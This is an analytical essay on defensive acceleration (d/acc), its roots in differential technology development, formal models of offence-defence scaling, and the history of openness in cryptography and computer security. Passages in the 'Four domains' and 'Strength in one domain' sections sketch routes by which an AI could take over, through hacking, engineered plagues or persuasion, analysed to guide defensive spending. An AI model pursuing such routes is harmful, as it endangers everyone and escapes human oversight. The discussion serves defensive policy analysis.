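# Defensive acceleration (d/acc) and distributed defence against AI risk, and what the history of open systems shows

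## What d/acc proposes and where it came from

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a programme for choosing which technologies to develop faster. Its supporters want quick progress in tools that protect people, such as vaccines, secure software, clean indoor air and ways to check rumours. They also want many people to have those tools, so that nobody has to rely on a single government or company for protection. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, coined the term in November 2023. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger with no owner that many computers maintain jointly, and d/acc applies much of its builders' outlook to other fields, including medicine and AI.

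The proposal responds to two fears about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. One fear is that humans lose control of it and it perhaps kills everyone. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, cited a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10% on average. The other fear is that AI does obey, and the few people who command it rule everybody else permanently. People in old empires kept some freedom because rulers had limited attention and distant officials carried out their orders badly. Modern transport reduced the effect of distance, and AI that can interpret the output of every camera and telephone might remove the limit on attention.

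The usual remedies for the first fear make the second worse. If a government licenses a handful of developers, or if states pool their work in one international project, a small group ends up with the power that people dread. Buterin reported nine small online polls on whether respondents would rather see one body hold advanced AI alone for ten years or everybody wait ten years. In all nine, most respondents chose to wait, by at least two to one in seven of them. The respondents were whoever happened to see the polls, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion, but they suggest that any plan to entrust AI to a single guardian would struggle to find one people accept.

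### Some terms

The *offence-defence balance* is the amount a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. The balance favours offence if every household needs a £500 door to stop a burglar with a £10 crowbar, and defence if a £5 bolt is enough. Technology shifts this balance, and d/acc proposes to shift it deliberately towards defence.

People often use three other words, *open*, *distributed* and *decentralised*, as if they meant the same thing. Anyone can inspect the design of an open system, and often copy and change it. A distributed system has its working parts spread out so that no single failure stops it. Control is decentralised when many independent parties hold authority. A search engine that runs in data centres on four continents is distributed, though one company controls it and keeps its code secret. A free program may publish all its code but have a single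 maintainer who accepts or rejects each change, so it is open but highly centralised. Ethereum is roughly all three. Because a system can have one of these properties without the others, evidence that open software is secure does not by itself show that decentralised control is safe.

A trained AI model consists largely of *parameters*, or *weights*, which are numbers adjusted during training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall them once others have copies. Publishing the weights lets many people use the model, but they cannot easily tell what it will do, because the numbers cannot be read like instructions. Nor does publication give them the chips and money to build the next model.

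### Before Buterin

People tried to give defence an advantage over attack long before the term d/acc existed. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who urged rulers not to attack their neighbours. They also developed defensive techniques and spread them to cities under attack, to make aggression impractical. But they wanted an authoritarian social order, so they shared d/acc's emphasis on defence but not its commitment to decentralisation.

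The modern idea dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that if a technology is feasible and lucrative, somebody will probably develop it, and that a world of many independent states with limited surveillance cannot fully enforce a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could end humanity if the banned technology is a self-replicating machine that could consume the biosphere. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological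 weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant getting defences in place before many independent powers could attack.

Bostrom did not object to central power in this version. He wanted societies to pursue surveillance vigorously because it would make regulation enforceable, and he accepted that in the extreme case a coalition might have to use force against a state that refused to join. He thought developments that help attack and defence equally were advantageous if "responsible" countries made them. He also wanted superintelligence early, because he thought we will have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with other dangers. Buterin kept Bostrom's concern with the order in which technologies are developed but dropped most of his politics.

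Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for people who fund and regulate research. They observed that responsible-innovation policy had mostly looked at one technology at a time, even though technologies affect one another's risks. Their model case is low-emission energy, where governments sped the arrival of cleaner substitutes and so made climate change less severe than it would have been. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), names three kinds of technology worth advancing to reduce risk: defensive technologies, such as a vaccine against a virus; safety technologies, which make the risky thing itself less risky; and low-risk substitutes, such as solar power for coal.

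To apply the principle, somebody must anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and somebody must be able to change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues judge that both are sometimes possible. That is a modest claim, but the climate example may make it look stronger than it is, because the harm from burning coal was well known for decades before solar panels became cheap. With AI or synthetic biology, the harm may occur before people agree on what it is.

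### The essay of November 2023

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for enthusiasm about technology and for building it through markets. A similar movement, effective accelerationism or *e/acc*, had been gaining followers that year. Its adherents hold that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible, without favouring some kinds over others. In mid-November the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after employees threatened to leave en masse. Buterin's essay appeared on 27 November, and Fortune (2023) presented it as a response to Andreessen.

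Buterin is sympathetic to much of e/acc. He thinks drug regulators delay far too much, and that losing even a decade of progress does enormous harm, given how much a century of better food, sanitation and medicine raised life expectancy. But he disagrees with e/acc about whether progress needs deliberate direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar power became cheap after decades of research funded by people worried about the climate. Profit alone would have produced neither. He also distrusts e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons, which seems to depend on the strongest military power always being one of the good guys.

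The OpenAI affair gave Buterin an example for the other side of his case. A structure built to stop a company from endangering the world had left the decision to a handful of people who acted on secret information and would not explain themselves. Buterin saw "far too many plans to save the world" of that kind. The "d" in d/acc therefore stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He described d/acc to accelerationists as a more selective subspecies of e/acc. To effective altruists, he described it as a rebranding of differential technology development with more weight on liberal and democratic values. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Bostrom's idea of differential technology development had circulated in it for years.

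*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), published two days after the essay, described it as a synthesis of ideas that people often take to be in tension. That description is fair and helps to explain the essay's warm reception, but the synthesis needs an argument for why defence and decentralisation belong in the same programme.

### Mountains and steppes

Buterin's answer is political. He argues that when defence is easy, a small community can hold off a larger one without joining an empire for protection. It can also govern itself loosely, because a mistake or a quarrel will not be fatal. Its members have less reason to police one another, too. Secure computers reduce the need to invade people's privacy to hunt down each hacker, and quickly available vaccines reduce the need to coerce people who spread disease.

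If defence is hard, everyone has reason to strike first or to seek protection from somebody strong. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) described the likely course as a war of all against all that eventually settles into "rule by the strongest". A would-be protector can also offer safety before any war starts, and then never leave. If this is right, whoever shifts the offence-defence balance also changes which forms of government can survive, whether they mean to or not.

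Buterin also argues in the essay that decentralised groups handle benefits much better than they handle harms, which is why even democratic organisations often leave the response to harm to a central board. He drew this conclusion from the long record of mob justice and from his experience advising Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that divides a pot of money among public projects according to how many people donate to each. He persuaded its organisers to let donors pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and lots of people hated it. Defensive technology offers a way round this problem because when it prevents a harm, the group does not have to decide whom to punish.

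Buterin drew his evidence from geography. Switzerland gives its cantons great power and decides major questions by referendum, and it has stayed independent in a dangerous region partly because of its mountains. The highlands of South-East Asia, which scholars call Zomia, sheltered peoples who lived without a state, an example Buterin took from James C. Scott's book *The Art of Not Being Governed*. He presented the Eurasian steppe, which is flat and open to any army on horseback, as the opposite of a "governance utopia". He also included island states, which water protects as mountains would, while still allowing easy trade.

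Buterin's mechanism is plausible, and his examples show it at work, but they do not show that it is strong. He picked three regions because they fit, and others fit badly. Denmark is flat and free, and Afghanistan is mountainous and has seldom been either peaceful or liberal. Even for Switzerland, Buterin gave half the credit to political skill, and the mountains did not stop a French army from occupying the country in 1798. Scott ended his account of Zomia at about the middle of the twentieth century, because by then roads, aircraft and telephones had let lowland states reach the hills. The balance had shifted toward those states even though the terrain had not changed, and a d/acc technology could lose its value in the same way.

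Buterin himself has noticed the most serious difficulty with d/acc. Castles made defence very easy, but under the feudalism that grew up around them, a lord who was safe behind his walls could do much as he liked to the peasants outside. In the 2025 essay, Buterin wrote that he meant defence as in Switzerland and Zomia, and *not* as in "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". The mountains in those two places shelter everyone who lives there. Easy defence does not produce freedom by itself, because ordinary people must also be able to afford the defence and run it without a lord. Somebody therefore has to secure decentralisation separately.

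### Four domains

Buterin divided defensive technology into four kinds. Two concern atoms, with physical defence at the large scale and biological defence at the small scale. The other two concern bits, and he separated them by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where everybody agrees, such as a break-in to your wallet, and information defence covers disputed ones, such as the spread of a claim that half the country believes.

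Biological defence includes air filtering, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that local facilities can make from published instructions. He hopes ordinary buildings will have enough protection that a new pandemic would not require a lockdown. Cyber defence includes hardened operating systems, secure chips in telephones, and cryptographic methods such as *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let people prove one fact, such as their citizenship, without revealing anything else about themselves. Information defence includes prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on the social network X when users who normally disagree both find the correction helpful. He admitted to stretching the category of information defence somewhat, since several of its tools help well-meaning people agree and do not defend anyone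 against anything. He also granted that some technologies can serve both attack and defence.

Physical defence gets the least attention of the four. Buterin thinks its most underrated part is tools that let people live tolerably without long international supply lines, such as local energy, food and manufacturing. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from blast and radiation. These tools are hard to use for attack, which makes them about the clearest example of d/acc. His other example is Starlink, the satellite network that kept Ukraine connected after Russia invaded in 2022. Starlink needs little equipment on the ground and has no single cable or mast that an enemy could cut to shut it down. SpaceX owns it, however, and decides where it works, so Ukraine swapped a dependence on vulnerable infrastructure for a dependence on a foreign company.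 That may well make sense in the middle of a war, but in the terms used above, Starlink is distributed without being decentralised.

Buterin conceded that none of the four domains deals with superintelligence directly. He doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in balance, and looked instead to a gradual merging of humans and machines, starting with AI tools under human control, then brain-computer interfaces, and eventually perhaps minds that are part human and part machine. By 2025 he had tied the domains more closely to superintelligence by asking how an AI would take over. It might break into our computers, release a plague, or persuade us to trust it or to distrust each other. Each of these routes falls within one of the domains, so every improvement in defence makes a takeover harder, though perhaps not hard enough to stop an AI that out-thinks every defender.

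### Leaving out a part

The 2025 essay also explained why d/acc needs its preference for defence. Without this preference, Buterin argued, d/acc would be e/acc with power spread out. That might prevent a dictatorship by whichever group one fears, but a world that favours attack is under constant threat of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes power permanently. Spreading power also doesn't help if AIs come to displace humans in general.

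Without decentralisation, d/acc becomes safety under central control. As an extreme example, Buterin quoted a thought experiment in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that streams video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. It comes from a later paper by Bostrom, whose thinking diverged widely from Buterin's despite their shared starting point. Buterin objects that the centre is often itself the source of danger, and he cites Covid as evidence. Governments had funded research of a kind that may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air, and compulsory measures provoked a lasting backlash. Whether such research started the pandemic remains unproven. The WHO example is stronger, because its mistake became official advice in much of the world. Still, to complete the argument that central bodies err badly,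 one would have to compare them with how decentralised ones would have handled the same situation.

Finally, without acceleration, d/acc would become an attempt to hold technology back. Buterin thinks this sacrifices too much and is unstable, because whoever cheats on the restraint gets ahead. He granted that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but said such strategies "cannot work forever". That is only an assertion, and non-proliferation is an awkward example for him because it has lasted for more than half a century and depends on inspectors and great powers rather than on a decentralised arrangement. He has since become a little more open to restraint. The same essay supports legal liability for AI harms and, if things look bad enough, a temporary worldwide cut in computing power.

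A defence that anyone may copy is also hard to fund. Much of its value goes to people who never pay for it, and a developer who gives up control over a product gives up the usual ways of charging for it. Buterin acknowledged that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were proprietary. He proposes better ways of funding public goods, a problem he has worked on for years, though he says earlier schemes tended to become popularity contests or to favour insiders.

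The label has spread. A conference of Ethereum developers in the autumn of 2024 gave a full day to d/acc, with speakers from biology, computer security and neurotechnology. Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people found companies, named its programme for defensive technology start-ups def/acc, which spells out only the defensive meaning of the "d". According to Buterin, some people call themselves d/acc yet describe their focus as "OFFENSE". He has continued to restate what he means by the term. In a post of 9 February 2026, which Coinspeaker (2026) reported, he wrote that both Ethereum and his view of how to build advanced AI are about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration". His practical suggestions were narrower: AI models that people run on their own machines, cryptographic checks on how a model behaves, and a way for AI programs to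 pay each other and settle disputes without a company in the middle.

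## How attack and defence scale

Buterin's programme works only if defenders have the resources to keep up with attackers. Political scientists and economists have built simple models of when they do, and these suggest that defence often brings little benefit until it is nearly complete.

### The balance as a price

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the classic account of the offence-defence balance in 1978. He considered both the relative cost of attack and defence and whether striking first gives an advantage. Later writers mostly considered only cost, and some treated it as a fixed ratio. They would put the balance at 3:1 if an invader needed $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defences.

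Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that a fixed ratio assumes the invader would need exactly $6 million to beat a defender who spends $2 million, and there is no reason this should be true. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, apparently in part because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of the gap. A wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. The balance therefore depends on how much both sides spend, as well as on what they buy.

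### Finding the flaws first

Garfinkel and Dafoe's clearest example is the *zero-day*, a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix it do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D and fixes them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. On average, their number is

A × (N − D) / N

so long as neither A nor D exceeds N. Take a program with 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, they will mostly be different ones, and the attacker ends up with 9 that work. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. When both sides improve at the same pace, the defender's position gets worse until they have each found half the flaws, and then it gets better. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive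 scaling.

The effort an attack takes follows the same pattern. If a system has 100 flaws, an attacker who wants one the defender has missed must find 2 when the defender has found 50, 10 when the defender has found 90, and all 100 when the defender has found 99. Going from 90 to 99 takes the defender a tenth more effort but multiplies the attacker's effort by ten. Most of the benefit of searching for flaws therefore comes at the end, which makes spending on security hard to justify early on.

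Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, and they give four conditions that together are enough to produce it. A full defence of any one point must stop an attack there. With enough spending, the defender must be able to defend every point fully. With less spending than that, there must be gaps worth exploiting. An attack that fails at every point must fail altogether.

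Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about defending every point. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works nine times in ten. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides scale up a hundredfold, 100 get through. In principle the ship could fire enough interceptors to block every path, but they would get in each other's way long before that, so more spending by both sides keeps helping the attacker.

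Biology may be hard for a similar reason. Nobody can list every pathogen that someone might design, so a defence that works against one germ at a time, as most vaccines do, cannot cover them all. Cleaning indoor air comes closer, because a filter can catch germs that nobody has identified. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

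AI matters in these models largely because it increases the amount of effort. A tool that finds flaws automatically is easy to copy, so it acts like a large increase in both A and D. Publishing a program's code also makes searching easier for both sides, and the security engineer Ross Anderson showed that in an ideal case the two effects cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-run effect of automated tools was ambiguous. More searching helps the attacker at first, but two sides with similar tools may find the same flaws, which favours the defender. In the long run, they expected defence to win if the tools could find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. That is hard to do for a program that changes every week, a case their simple model doesn't cover because it includes no new flaws.

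*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the result also depends on companies investing in defence, since an attacker who spends something will have the advantage over a defender who spends nothing. For example, a hospital running ten-year-old software doesn't benefit from a fix until someone installs it.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because modest forces are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any wars are large. When attack has a big advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage. So a technology that moves two states from a big offensive advantage to a moderate one could leave both worse off. I would not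 apply this to engineered plagues, where one attack could kill millions even in a short war. But the model is a reason not to assume that each step toward defence is an improvement.

### When attackers adapt

A software flaw stays fixed once someone has repaired it properly. Many other defences wear out. A filter that recognises fraudulent emails works until the fraudsters learn to write different ones. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this kind of defence, and in his model AI helps the attacker in two ways: it makes attacks stronger, and it makes existing defences less effective. The chance of a breach is

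q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

where q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is the boost that AI gives to attacks, d is the defender's investment in AI, s is how well that investment works in general, and δ is how much of its effect survives the attacker's efforts to get round it. Suppose q₀ is 50% and the defender has invested enough to make δds equal to 3. If the attacker has no AI, h is 1 and the chance of a breach is 20%. If the attacker's AI doubles h, the chance rises to 33%. If it also halves δ, the chance is 44%, and the defender has lost most of what the investment bought.

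This gives the attacker a reason to spend more when the defender does, because a larger defence leaves more to undermine. But in the middle range of Bono's model, the attacker's best level of investment rises with the defender's spending only up to a point, then falls once the defence is strong enough to make attacking a poor use of money. Here too, a partial defence may provoke more attacks than it prevents.

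A large company has many entry points to protect, including its email, its laptops and its suppliers' connections. Bono's main result is that the effect of adding more depends on how much the warning signs noticed at one help the company spot attacks at the others. If they don't help at all, and the company's effort is spread more thinly as entry points are added, its protection at each point shrinks toward nothing. If every warning helps fully everywhere, the number of entry points stops mattering. But no company sees the attacks on all the others. Bono argues that companies therefore spend too little on shared warnings and too much on private defences, which often only divert the attacker to another company. He did not derive this argument formally, and the whole model is theoretical, with no data to test it. He also acknowledges that when an attacker gets in through a trusted supplier,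 shared warnings can help customers notice what the attacker does next but don't stop the original break-in from spreading.

### The weakest member, the best member and the sum

When many people share the work of defence, the result depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three possibilities in 1983, and Varian applied them to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ be the efforts of n people.

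In the summed-effort case, safety depends on x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Varian's example is a city wall whose strength comes from the total work of its builders. A computing example might be a program that many volunteers test for faults. Vaccination is close to this case, because an outbreak can die out when enough people are immune, even if some are not.

In the weakest-member case, safety depends on min(x₁, …, xₙ). This applies to a wall that attackers can climb at its lowest point, and to a company network that can be opened entirely with a single stolen password.

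In the best-member case, safety depends on the largest individual effort, max(x₁, …, xₙ). Varian imagines a city with several walls, where only the highest one matters. If one researcher finds a flaw and publishes a repair that installs itself, everyone is safe from that flaw, however little the others did.

Suppose five organisations put in efforts of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1. The sum is 33, the maximum is 8 and the minimum is 1. If a sixth joins with an effort of 0.5, the sum rises slightly and the maximum stays the same, but the minimum falls by half. This is why distributed defence does badly when security depends on the weakest member. Varian showed that when effort is a bigger burden for some people than for others, adding people makes a system more reliable if their efforts sum and less reliable if the weakest effort decides, because a bigger group is more likely to include somebody for whom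 the burden is very high. The more careful members then cut back to match the least careful one, since they gain nothing by doing more.

In the summed-effort case of Varian's model, whoever has the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work, and everybody else free rides. The total effort falls short of what would be best for the group, and adding people doesn't raise it unless a newcomer has more to gain relative to the cost than anybody already there.

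Distributing a system can make an attack harder or easier, depending on what the attacker wants. Suppose ten offices each keep a copy of a file, and each has an independent 10% chance of a serious break-in during the year. An attacker who wants to destroy the file has to break into all ten, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. An attacker who wants to read it needs to break into only one, and the chance of that is 65%. Extra copies therefore make loss much less likely but theft more likely, and people who call distributed systems robust are usually thinking about loss.

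Varian also found that the weakest-member case does not get worse as members are added if they are all identical. This suggests that making members more alike would help. Phones that update themselves do this by giving careless owners nearly the same protection as careful ones. But the updates have to be right, because millions of identical phones share the same flaws. Automatic updates may also give one company control over everyone's security, which is the dependence that d/acc set out to avoid.

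### A thousand actors

The same problem appears if the danger is that any one of many people might cause a catastrophe. Suppose n independent actors each have a probability p of attempting one in a given year, and defences stop a share d of attempts. Any one actor then succeeds with probability p(1 − d), and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Nobody has measured p, so these figures are illustrative. If 1,000 actors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in a given year, the yearly risk without defences is about 63%. If defences stop 99% of attempts, the risk falls to about 1%.

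| Share of attempts stopped | Yearly risk, 1,000 actors | Yearly risk, 10,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

Each time the number of actors grows tenfold, the share of attempts that get past defences must fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same. As a dangerous technology gets cheaper, the number of actors who can use it grows every year without anyone deciding that it should.

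An alternative is to give the technology to a single monopolist who has a 5% chance each year of abusing it catastrophically. Without defences, the monopolist is much safer than the thousand. The two are about equal when defences stop 95% of attempts, and above that the thousand are safer. This is the simplest case for d/acc, and it shows how good the defences have to be. If the 5% is instead the monopolist's total chance of ever abusing the power, the comparison changes, because a 1% yearly risk adds up to more than 5% by the sixth year.

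The comparison also treats the two disasters as equally bad, though a monopolist's abuse may be harder to reverse. The 5% figure may also be wrong. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, an interview by the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin suggests imagining that a randomly chosen major government takes over the world. Many people who would trust their own government with that power would not trust one chosen at random. Somebody could also steal the technology from the monopolist, so a fair estimate of the monopolist's risk would add the chance of theft to the chance of misuse.

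The assumption that actors are independent is more misleading than any of this. Suppose all 1,000 actors run the same AI system, and in one year out of a thousand a fault turns every copy harmful at once. Each actor is as dangerous as before, but the yearly chance of trouble without defences falls from 63% to 0.1%. Defences that stop 99% of attempts barely reduce that chance, because in the bad year they face a thousand attempts together and about ten get through.

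Real attackers probably fall in between. They copy each other's methods and learn from each other's failures, so a defence that stopped 99% of last year's attempts may stop only 90% of attempts by people who have studied it. In the example, that would raise the yearly risk from 1% to 9.5%. But good defences may discourage people from trying, which would lower p. The formula includes neither effect, and I doubt anyone knows which is larger.

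### Sorting the technologies

So far I have assumed that we can tell which technologies are defensive, but Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that we often can, and gives five examples. A nuclear force that can survive a first strike and retaliate can destroy a country, but its purpose is to deter nuclear war. A missile shield looks purely defensive, but its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or let companies and governments control them. Vaccines become a weapon if one group withholds them from another, though Nielsen thinks they are clearly defensive on balance. Bostrom warned against kinds of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change.

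Nielsen was struck that well-informed people often told him one of these cases was obvious, but disagreed with each other about the answer. He considers flame-retardant building materials a clear case of a technology that lowers risk. I would hesitate even there, because asbestos was a flame-retardant building material and it causes cancer.

Which side a technology favours can also change. The Mohists' fortifications reduced the toll of invasions until siege weapons improved enough to overcome them, according to *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*. In the zero-day model, the same flaw-finding tool helps attackers on balance when both sides use it a little and defenders when both use it a lot. Whether such a tool is defensive therefore depends on how thoroughly defenders will use it, and can't be decided by examining the tool alone.

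Buterin accepts that some technologies serve both attack and defence. His best reply is that a category can be useful even if its edges are unclear, and that plenty of clearly defensive work remains to be done. In the same interview he complained that early detection of outbreaks, air filtering and similar measures still weren't happening, though they needed no authoritarianism and at most about $5 billion of government money. A funder could pay for these without deciding whether geoengineering is defensive. Buterin is also cautious about the unclear cases, and warned that people might start building weapons because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that somebody was using them in a quite different war.

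I think this reply succeeds for air filters but is much weaker for AI. A filter cleans the air whoever owns it, but an AI system that is good at finding flaws or designing proteins can do so for attackers as well as defenders. d/acc's preference for spreading technology addresses one of Nielsen's worries, because people who can make their own vaccine have less to fear from a group that withholds it. But spreading flaw-finding tools also gives them to attackers. Nielsen wants people to judge repeatedly whether a technology really lowers risk, using independent assessments from different sources, and to study which past technologies had surprising effects. This would at least identify a technology that had shifted from favouring defence to favouring attack, though perhaps some years late.

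### Strength in one domain, weakness in another

Buterin divides defence into several domains, and strong defence in one can make up for weakness in another when an attack has to get through both. Suppose computer security stops 99% of attacks and biological defence stops half. If a terrorist has to steal a pathogen's design from a well-guarded laboratory computer and then cause an outbreak, one attempt in 200 succeeds. But if the terrorist can get the design from a published paper, computer security is irrelevant, and half the attempts succeed.

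An attacker who can choose the route will usually look for one that avoids strong defences. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, studied a contest of this kind, in which the defending group is only as strong as its weakest member and the attacking group is as strong as its best. When everyone on a side has the same amount at stake, the stable outcome has only one active attacker, while all the defenders have to stay active.

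Buterin thinks an AI might take over through computers, disease or persuasion. It would need only one of these routes, so overall safety seems to depend on the weakest defence, although the routes overlap. An AI that wanted to release a plague might need to break into a laboratory's computers or persuade somebody to mix the ingredients, so good defences in computing and public information would also help protect against disease. That help lasts only until the AI finds a route that needs neither hacking nor persuasion. Defenders with more money should generally spend it on blocking the easiest remaining route, which may well be biology if the study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is right.

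## Openness in computer security

Many people who want AI to be open say that experience in computer security has already shown that openness helps defenders more than attackers.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, used this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) against proposals to license the developers of the most capable AI models. He noted that nearly every website runs on open-source software such as the Linux operating system, though many sceptics had thought such projects crazy. He argued that if everyone had the best AI, most people would use it to create and protect, and experts of every kind would notice threats that a few company employees would miss. He thought computer security had already shown this, because security specialists regard relying on secrecy as "ineffective and dangerous". He granted that open source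 does not solve every problem.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a similar history in a July 2024 post. Computer companies had once sold their own closed versions of the Unix operating system, and Linux, which anyone could change, eventually overtook them. He expected AI to go the same way, and thought open models would be safer because more people could examine them. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced (Fortune, 2025). The poor reception of Meta's Llama 4 model had forced a change of strategy, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, and the company went back to closed models for a while. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop. In October it released the weights of the much larger Muse Spark (Reuters, *Meta releases open-weight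 Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). The same month it launched its most capable models through its own programming interface and by subscription (Meta, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*). A company's release policy depends a good deal on its commercial position, so these reversals are poor evidence either way about the history.

### Locks and ciphers

The usual first example is the lock-picking of Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, in London during the Great Exhibition of 1851. Hobbs opened a Chubb "detector" lock, which jammed if anyone tampered with it, in about 25 minutes. He then spent about 51 hours over 16 days opening a lock that the Bramah company had kept in its Piccadilly window for some sixty years, with a prize of 200 guineas for anyone who could pick it. Some people complained that he was teaching burglars their trade. A treatise based on his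 work, published in 1853, replied that burglars already knew much more about it than honest people did, so public discussion mostly helped customers.

Chubb and Bramah had both patented their locks, so the designs were not secret. Customers didn't know how the locks could be defeated, so the story supports publishing flaws more than publishing designs. Hobbs also had a motive that most people lacked, because he was promoting a rival American lock. Although the Bramah lock had a public design and a standing prize, it took about sixty years for someone with the skill and motive to pick it.

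In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He reasoned that an army has to give its cipher system to many people, and the enemy will sooner or later capture one of them. The army can change a key in minutes, but replacing the whole system may take years.

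Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the design, but they don't have to publish it. A government can follow the principle and still keep a cipher secret as an extra obstacle, as the US National Security Agency does with some of its own. The principle also depends on having a small secret to protect, such as a key, and an open-weight AI model has no equivalent.

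The Clipper chip shows what can go wrong when few outsiders may examine a design. The US government announced it in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority decrypt them. The National Security Agency had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. With each call the chip sent a block of data from which officials could recover the key to that call, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop callers from sending a fake block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, noticed that the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could generate random blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average with the device he tested, and it let the caller use the chip's strong encryption without officials being able to decrypt the call.

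Blaze found this by experimenting with a working device, without knowing the cipher. When the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, outside cryptographers soon broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not the full cipher. The cipher therefore seems to have been sound, and the mistake was in the system built around it.

The US government chose its next civilian cipher through an open competition. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited designs from anywhere in the world, and it published the 15 that qualified so that anyone could attack them. Cryptographers broke one of them, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST narrowed the field to five in 1999 and chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following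 year. The best published attack on the full 128-bit version reduces the work of guessing a key by only about a factor of four, which is too little to be useful in practice.

The AES competition is probably the best example of openness working. Each team could improve its own chances by breaking another team's cipher, which gave skilled people a reason to look for flaws. The process was also centralised, with one agency setting the rules and picking the winner, so AES is evidence for open design but provides very little evidence about decentralised control.

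TETRA is a radio standard from 1995 that police forces, ambulance services and operators of critical infrastructure use in more than a hundred countries. The European standards body ETSI gave its ciphers only to organisations that signed confidentiality agreements. Researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio, and in July 2023 they announced that one of them, TEA1, shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits. This leaves about four billion possible keys instead of about 10²⁴, and an ordinary computer can try them all in about a minute. ETSI answered that export rules had determined the cipher's strength. If so, its designers knew it was weak, and the secrecy hid this for more than 25 years from those who relied on it. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows who else had discovered the weakness. ETSI decided later in 2023 to publish the ciphers.

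These cases may make secrecy look worse than it is on average, because secret systems that never fail rarely make the news. Skipjack held up after it was published, and Midnight Blue found no comparable shortcut in TEA2, the TETRA cipher that European police use. But customers could not have known that TEA2 was stronger than TEA1 without trusting the supplier, which is a good reason not to rely on a secret design for security, even though some secret designs are good.

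### Flaws in plain view

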